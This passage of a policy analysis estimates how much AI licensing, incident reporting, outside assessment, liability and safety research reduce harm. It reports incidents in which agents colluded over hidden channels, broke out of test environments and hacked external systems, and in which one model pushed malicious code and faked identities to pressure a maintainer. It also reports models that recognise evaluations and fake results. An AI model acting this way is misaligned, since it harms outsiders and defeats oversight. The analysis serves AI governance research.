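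Developers can also stay below a training-compute threshold on purpose, in ways that have no equivalent for aviation's seat thresholds. Ansari cites four methods: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. For example, he says an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model did more computation in use.

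A lower threshold would cover more of these models, along with many that pose little danger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would miss even more of the efficient models.

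Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use thresholds to pick out models for closer scrutiny, update them, and add other measures. The EU can already designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk. A government could also avoid sorting models by licensing companies according to their revenue or research spending, though a small company with an efficient model might then escape licensing.

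These replies work better as a defense of disclosure laws than of licensing laws, because mistakes do more harm under licensing. A disclosure law that wrongly covers a harmless model creates some extra paperwork, but a licensing law that does so delays the model's release. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) raises the same concern about overly broad definitions.

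A licensing trigger based on what a model can do would be more accurate, and Cantwell proposes heavier oversight for systems that show dangerous capabilities. But someone would first have to test every model that might need a licence, and a model that could detect those tests could avoid the requirement by doing badly on them.

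## Estimated safety returns of AI licensing and the alternatives

Requiring a licence before release might reduce the expected harm from frontier AI by about 5 to 13 percent, depending on the kind of harm. The reduction would be smaller if developers moved their work to countries with weaker rules. These figures come from a simple model whose inputs are mostly judgements. Expert surveys that rate licensing and its alternatives on a common scale are hard to find, so there is little to check the figures against.

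### How a licence reduces harm

A licence prevents harm only if the dangerous activity needs one, reviewers find the danger, and the developer then fixes it:

return = c × d × f

Coverage, c, is the share of expected harm that comes from activity the licence covers. Detection, d, is the chance that reviewers find a danger that the developer would otherwise have missed or left alone. The last input, f, is the chance that the finding leads to an effective fix. The baseline is a developer that does only its own safety work.

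Coverage and detection both have to be weighted by harm. A law that covers 95 percent of models achieves little if the other 5 percent pose most of the danger, and reviewers achieve little if they find many small faults but miss the large ones.

Suppose that c is 0.6, d is 0.4 and f is 0.7. The return is then 0.168, so the licence removes about 17 percent of expected harm. All three values are assumptions:

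| Input | Value | What aviation suggests | What AI evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.6 | Nothing useful, because seats are easy to count | Lower, if the licence applies only at release |
| Detection | 0.4 | Very uncertain, since the FAA missed the flaw in the 737 MAX | Lower, if models recognise tests |
| Fix | 0.7 | High when a regulator can refuse approval | About 0.5 when the advice is voluntary |

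Aviation also gives a rough check on the product of the last two inputs, d × f. Official approvals might prevent about 40 percent of the fatal accidents that factory-built private aircraft would otherwise have. All of these aircraft need approval, so that figure corresponds to d × f, which is 0.28 in the AI example. A lower value for AI seems reasonable, because tests predict an aircraft's behaviour in service much better than they predict an AI system's.

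The inputs multiply, so raising any of them by a tenth raises the return by a tenth. They differ in how uncertain they are. This table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Plausible range | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.3–0.9 | 8–25% |
| Detection | 0.05–0.7 | 2–29% |
| Fix | 0.4–0.9 | 10–22% |

Detection matters most. If reviewers find one danger in twenty, even a well-enforced law with wide coverage does very little.

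### What recent incidents suggest about the inputs

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing. In July, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how the agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during cybersecurity evaluations that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

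A licence that governs release would not have controlled how any of these tests ran, which is a reason to set coverage well below 1. However, developers watch their tests closely and keep the transcripts, so similar incidents in ordinary use may be harder to notice.

Coverage can also fail inside a company whose stated safeguards are good. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A reviewer who tested only the public product would have found the filters working.

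The evidence on detection comes from another incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026 when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges of the same kind and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

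| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 60% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Anthropic's Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0% |

A reviewer would probably approve Opus 5.5 on these results. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to reason that their behaviour was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests.

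Questioning a model may not help either. The researchers recreated the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 was more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

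There is less evidence on fixes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations. According to METR (2025), OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. A regulator that can refuse permission should get a larger share adopted. But a developer can respond to a requirement with a bad fix, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to the 737 MAX largely to satisfy certification rules.

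### Subtracting the harm from delay and relocation

Licensing can also cause harm. It delays models that would have done some good, such as finding software flaws before attackers do, and it may push developers to places with weaker rules. Higher air fares have a similar effect when they push travellers onto more dangerous roads. A fuller version of the model is:

net return = c × (1 − m) × d × f − c × m × (r − 1) − delay

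Here m is the share of covered activity that moves away, and r is how risky that activity becomes compared with before. The last term is the harm caused by delay.

If a tenth of the activity moves and becomes 50 percent riskier, the illustrative return falls from 17 to 12 percent before subtracting anything for delay. It reaches zero if 36 percent moves. Both m and r are guesses, and there is no aviation result to base them on, because an airline can't serve a country's passengers from somewhere else. Regulators of a large market could limit relocation by requiring a licence to sell there, wherever the developer is based, but a developer could still train a dangerous model abroad and use it internally.

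Delaying a slightly better chatbot for a month does little harm, but the same delay for a model that helps defenders could do more harm than the review prevents, especially if attackers already have something comparable.

### Three kinds of harm

A single return hides large differences between kinds of harm. The next table gives separate assumptions for a licence that developers need before release:

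| Harm | Coverage | Detection | Fix | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent accidents | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Deliberate misuse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Rare catastrophe with no earlier warning | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 5% |

Frequent accidents include agents that delete data, leak secrets or break into systems. Detection is only 0.3 because customers complain about such faults, so developers would find and fix many of them anyway. This class is the most like aviation, where established companies often did what the rules later required.

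Detection is higher for misuse because reviewers can test the safeguards by attacking them. Coverage is lower because people who want to cause harm can use stolen models, foreign models or models below the legal threshold. Ansari notes that compression can also make capable models small enough to run on consumer hardware, where no provider sees the requests. The fix is also less reliable because attackers keep looking for new ways around the safeguards.

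The third class covers events with no smaller-scale precedent, such as a model escaping human control or helping to start a pandemic. Reviewers don't know exactly what to look for, and a model capable of such harm may be good at recognising tests. The assumed value of 0.15 could easily be several times too high or too low. Coverage is low because the danger may arise while the developer is still using the model internally. The chance of a fix is higher, assuming a regulator who found such a danger would refuse permission.

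A 5 percent cut in catastrophic harm prevents more harm than a 13 percent cut in accidental harm if the expected harm from catastrophes is more than about 2.6 times the expected harm from accidents. Many advocates of licensing believe the ratio is far higher. Aviation statistics can't be used to estimate it.

### Incident reporting and independent investigation

Incident reporting works after something has gone wrong. It therefore needs a slightly different formula:

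return = share of incidents reported × chance of finding the cause × chance of a fix × share of harm that comes from repeats

Reporting removes about 17 percent of the harm from frequent accidents if the four inputs are assumed to be 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. For misuse, assumed inputs of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 give a reduction of 8 percent. For a catastrophe with no earlier warning, the last input is close to zero almost by definition, so reporting removes almost none of the harm.

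UK AISI's response to its own incident is a good example of how the process works. Its *Incident Report* describes how general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 122 and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The agents had open internet access, nobody was monitoring them live, and some tasks were misconfigured so that they seemed impossible to complete without breaking the rules. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that each task has an intended solution.

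It is too early to know whether these changes will prevent another incident. Such incidents are also easy to miss. The behaviour began three days before the alert, and a human maintainer kept the malicious code out of the project by refusing it.

Anthropic's search for similar cases gives a rough idea of what share of their incidents companies find. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. Anthropic later found a fourth, by then about seven months old, in transcripts the scan had missed, which it came across while gathering material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Finding three of four incidents in the first scan would support a reporting share of 0.75, but four cases are too few to rely on, and less careful companies would presumably find a smaller share.

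Independent investigation is still voluntary in the United States. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, work at its offices for six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published a 91-page report. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to disclose this much detail. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, which would resemble the NTSB.

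Such a body would have plenty to study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. But, as with aviation's safety reports, the count alone can't show whether such incidents are becoming more common.

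Companies will report less if each report can become evidence against them in court. This is the main argument for separating reports from liability, and evidence from aviation gives it some support. Reports rose about tenfold when NASA, which could not punish pilots, took over the reporting program from the FAA. But broad protection could leave victims unable to prove what a company knew. A sensible compromise would protect the report itself and let courts obtain the underlying logs and emails. New York and other states with reporting laws also need a way to share confidential reports with each other, and Narayan suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have.

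Reporting a hazard does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. If those reports are accurate, the warning did not prevent the attack.

### Outside assessment

Outside assessors do much the same work as a licensing agency but cannot refuse permission, so the original formula applies, with the same detection values. If assessors cover half of the relevant activity and companies fix half of the problems they find, the return is 8 percent for accidents and 4 percent for a catastrophe without warning. For misuse, the return is 7 percent if assessors cover 35 percent of the activity and companies fix 40 percent of the problems. These coverage values assume that assessors would reach somewhat less of the activity behind accidents and misuse than a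 licence would, but more of the internal work where a catastrophe could begin.

Independent evaluators' access has grown quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to employees' and would publish its results. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These arrangements can cover internal models before release, which most licensing proposals would not.

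Assessors sometimes find problems that companies have missed. METR's list of updates includes two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. In each, one or two people spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities. This is probably the best evidence that assessment makes a practical difference, though it does not show how much harm the vulnerabilities would have caused.

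Reviews of companies' written risk reports have had subtler results. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the claim, partly because a staff survey was too small and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since. The review improved the argument, but there is no sign that it changed the risk.

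In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's own early warning threshold. METR can only publish this view, whereas an airline inspector who reached a similar one could demand a response.

Companies also control much of what the public sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Anthropic also held a veto over an earlier, lighter review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes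 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but made no redactions to it.

Assessors who depend on companies for access may also go easy on them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving several companies, METR acknowledged that it had let participants withdraw silently and had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, which less scrupulous assessors might not do.

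Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often. They propose rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and an official body to oversee the auditors.

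### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a financial reason to look for dangers itself. Its effect depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for:

return = share of harm the company can pay × chance that a court holds it responsible × fall in risk under full liability

For accidents, assumed values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give 9 percent. The 0.2 is loosely based on the effects of the 1994 law on small aircraft. Accidents fell by 11 to 14 percent after owners and pilots took on more of the cost, but this was in private flying, so the result is only a rough guide.

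Developers are less likely to be held responsible for misuse, because a criminal uses the model to cause the harm. With values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the return is 3 percent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to nuclear power as a precedent for holding developers responsible, since plant operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate.

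The incentive nearly disappears for a catastrophe, because a company that can pay $50 billion bears the full cost of a $1 billion accident but only 5 percent of a $1 trillion one. Replacing 0.9 with 0.05 in the formula gives a return of half a percent. American law already caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry. The cap makes compensation quicker but doesn't reduce the possible damage.

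Courts can at least demand more than an industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court found the owner negligent because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a court could hold an AI developer to a published safety standard that most of its competitors ignored.

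The recent evidence on AI liability is mainly legal theory. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Insurers could require good safety practice as a condition of cover, as they did with simulator training for company pilots. But some are asking to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would remove their reason to inspect those risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly.

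### Technical safety research

Research could reduce harm more than any rule, or achieve nothing. Its return depends on whether it produces a method that works, whether developers adopt it, and how much harm it prevents if they do. Multiplying estimates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 for these factors gives an expected 12 percent reduction in harm from accidents. The same calculation gives 8 percent for misuse (0.4, 0.5 and 0.4) and 7 percent for catastrophe (0.3, 0.6 and 0.4). These estimates are the least reliable in the comparison.

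Technology that airlines adopted without a mandate probably accounts for more of aviation's safety gain than licensing does, which gives some reason to hope that AI safety can improve without a mandate. But airlines also had commercial reasons to buy jets, and AI developers have no such reason to adopt a safety method that makes a model slower or less useful.

UK AISI recently tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models reduced the risk of biological misuse. The filtering was effective and affected little else, but people might be able to undo it by training the model further, which is a serious weakness when anyone can download the model.

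Research also makes the other measures work better. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because its reasoning often treated the situation as simulated. In the 100 scenarios, 89 percent of its runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. If better tests raised detection of rare catastrophes from 0.15 to 0.4, the return from licensing would rise from 5 to 13 percent, and the return from outside assessment from 4 to 10 percent.

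### Which rankings survive

The table gives each measure's return on its own, with a plausible range in brackets. The ranges reflect variation in the inputs, but exclude cases where all of them are at their best or worst at once.

| Measure | Frequent accidents | Deliberate misuse | Rare catastrophe | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 13% (3–30) | 10% (2–25) | 5% (0–20) | Models may recognise the tests |
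| Licensing, if a tenth of activity relocates | 8% | 7% | 2% | Other countries' rules |
| Reporting and investigation | 17% (5–30) | 8% (2–15) | under 1% (0–3) | An incident has to happen first |
| Outside assessment | 8% (2–20) | 7% (2–15) | 4% (0–15) | Companies control access and can ignore findings |
| Liability and insurance | 9% (2–20) | 3% (0–10) | under 1% (0–3) | Companies can't pay for the worst harm |
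| Technical safety research | 12% (2–30) | 8% (2–20) | 7% (0–30) | It may not produce a method that works |

The ranges overlap so much that most of the order could change. The firmest result is that reporting and liability rank lowest in the catastrophe column. Reporting depends on lessons from earlier incidents, and liability depends on the company being able to pay, so neither can do much about an unprecedented disaster, whatever values one chooses for the other inputs.

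Reporting's lead on frequent accidents is less secure. Licensing overtakes it if reviewers find more than 41 percent of dangers. That threshold rises to 54 percent if a tenth of activity relocates. Reporting's estimated return also falls to 12 percent if companies report only 40 percent of incidents. Reporting would still be a good first choice for frequent accidents, because it doesn't require agreement on what a safe model looks like.

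Licensing's advantage over outside assessment doesn't depend on how good the tests are, provided both groups use the same ones. For accidents and misuse, the advantage comes from wider coverage and the power to require fixes. For catastrophes, it comes only from that power, because embedded assessors can reach more of a company's internal work. Licensing falls behind on accidents if official reviewers find fewer than 60 percent as many dangers as embedded assessors would, and on catastrophes if they find fewer than 78 percent as many. Relocation also removes most or all of licensing's advantage.

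For misuse, no ranking is reliable, except that liability is probably near the bottom.

Requiring the licence earlier would help most with catastrophes. If developers needed permission before using powerful models internally, coverage might rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and the return from 5 to 8 percent. Raising detection to 0.4 would still add more than twice as much to the return.

### Where licensing helps the other measures and where it competes with them

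A government can combine these measures, and a licence could strengthen several of them by requiring developers to report incidents, give assessors full access and carry insurance. If compulsory reporting raised the share of incidents reported from 0.6 to 0.9, reporting's return on accidents would rise from 17 to 26 percent, a gain nearly as large as the return from the licence review itself.

Requiring reports could also make them less useful. If developers feared losing their licence and wrote every report with lawyers present, investigators might find the cause 40 percent of the time rather than 60. The return would fall back to 17 percent, erasing the gain. It therefore makes sense for a separate body to receive the reports, as NASA does for the FAA.

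If licensing and reporting worked independently, licensing at 13 percent and reporting at 17 percent would together remove about 28 percent of accidental harm. In practice both would often catch the same faults, so the total would be lower.

The most serious conflict between licensing and the alternatives is over staff. METR's updates from March to early November 2026 list eight evaluations, reviews and stress tests, all concerning Anthropic or OpenAI. Money may not be the main constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If a licensing agency needed ten experts for each 30-day review, a developer that released four models in seven weeks would occupy about 24 experts full-time. In a year, the same people could carry out about 200 stress tests like the one at OpenAI, which took two people three weeks. If the licence reviews were mostly routine, moving experts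 into them would make AI less safe.

Governments could reduce this conflict by letting outside auditors do the reviews. A bipartisan House bill would require the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that California's legislature has also advanced a framework for independent verification. But accreditation doesn't create more experts, and compulsory audits could increase demand faster than auditors can train people.

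Reviewing companies would take fewer people than reviewing every model. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring for the rest. An agency could attach a licence to the periodic review and leave most model testing to embedded assessors. The agency would then need the power to act on the assessors' findings.
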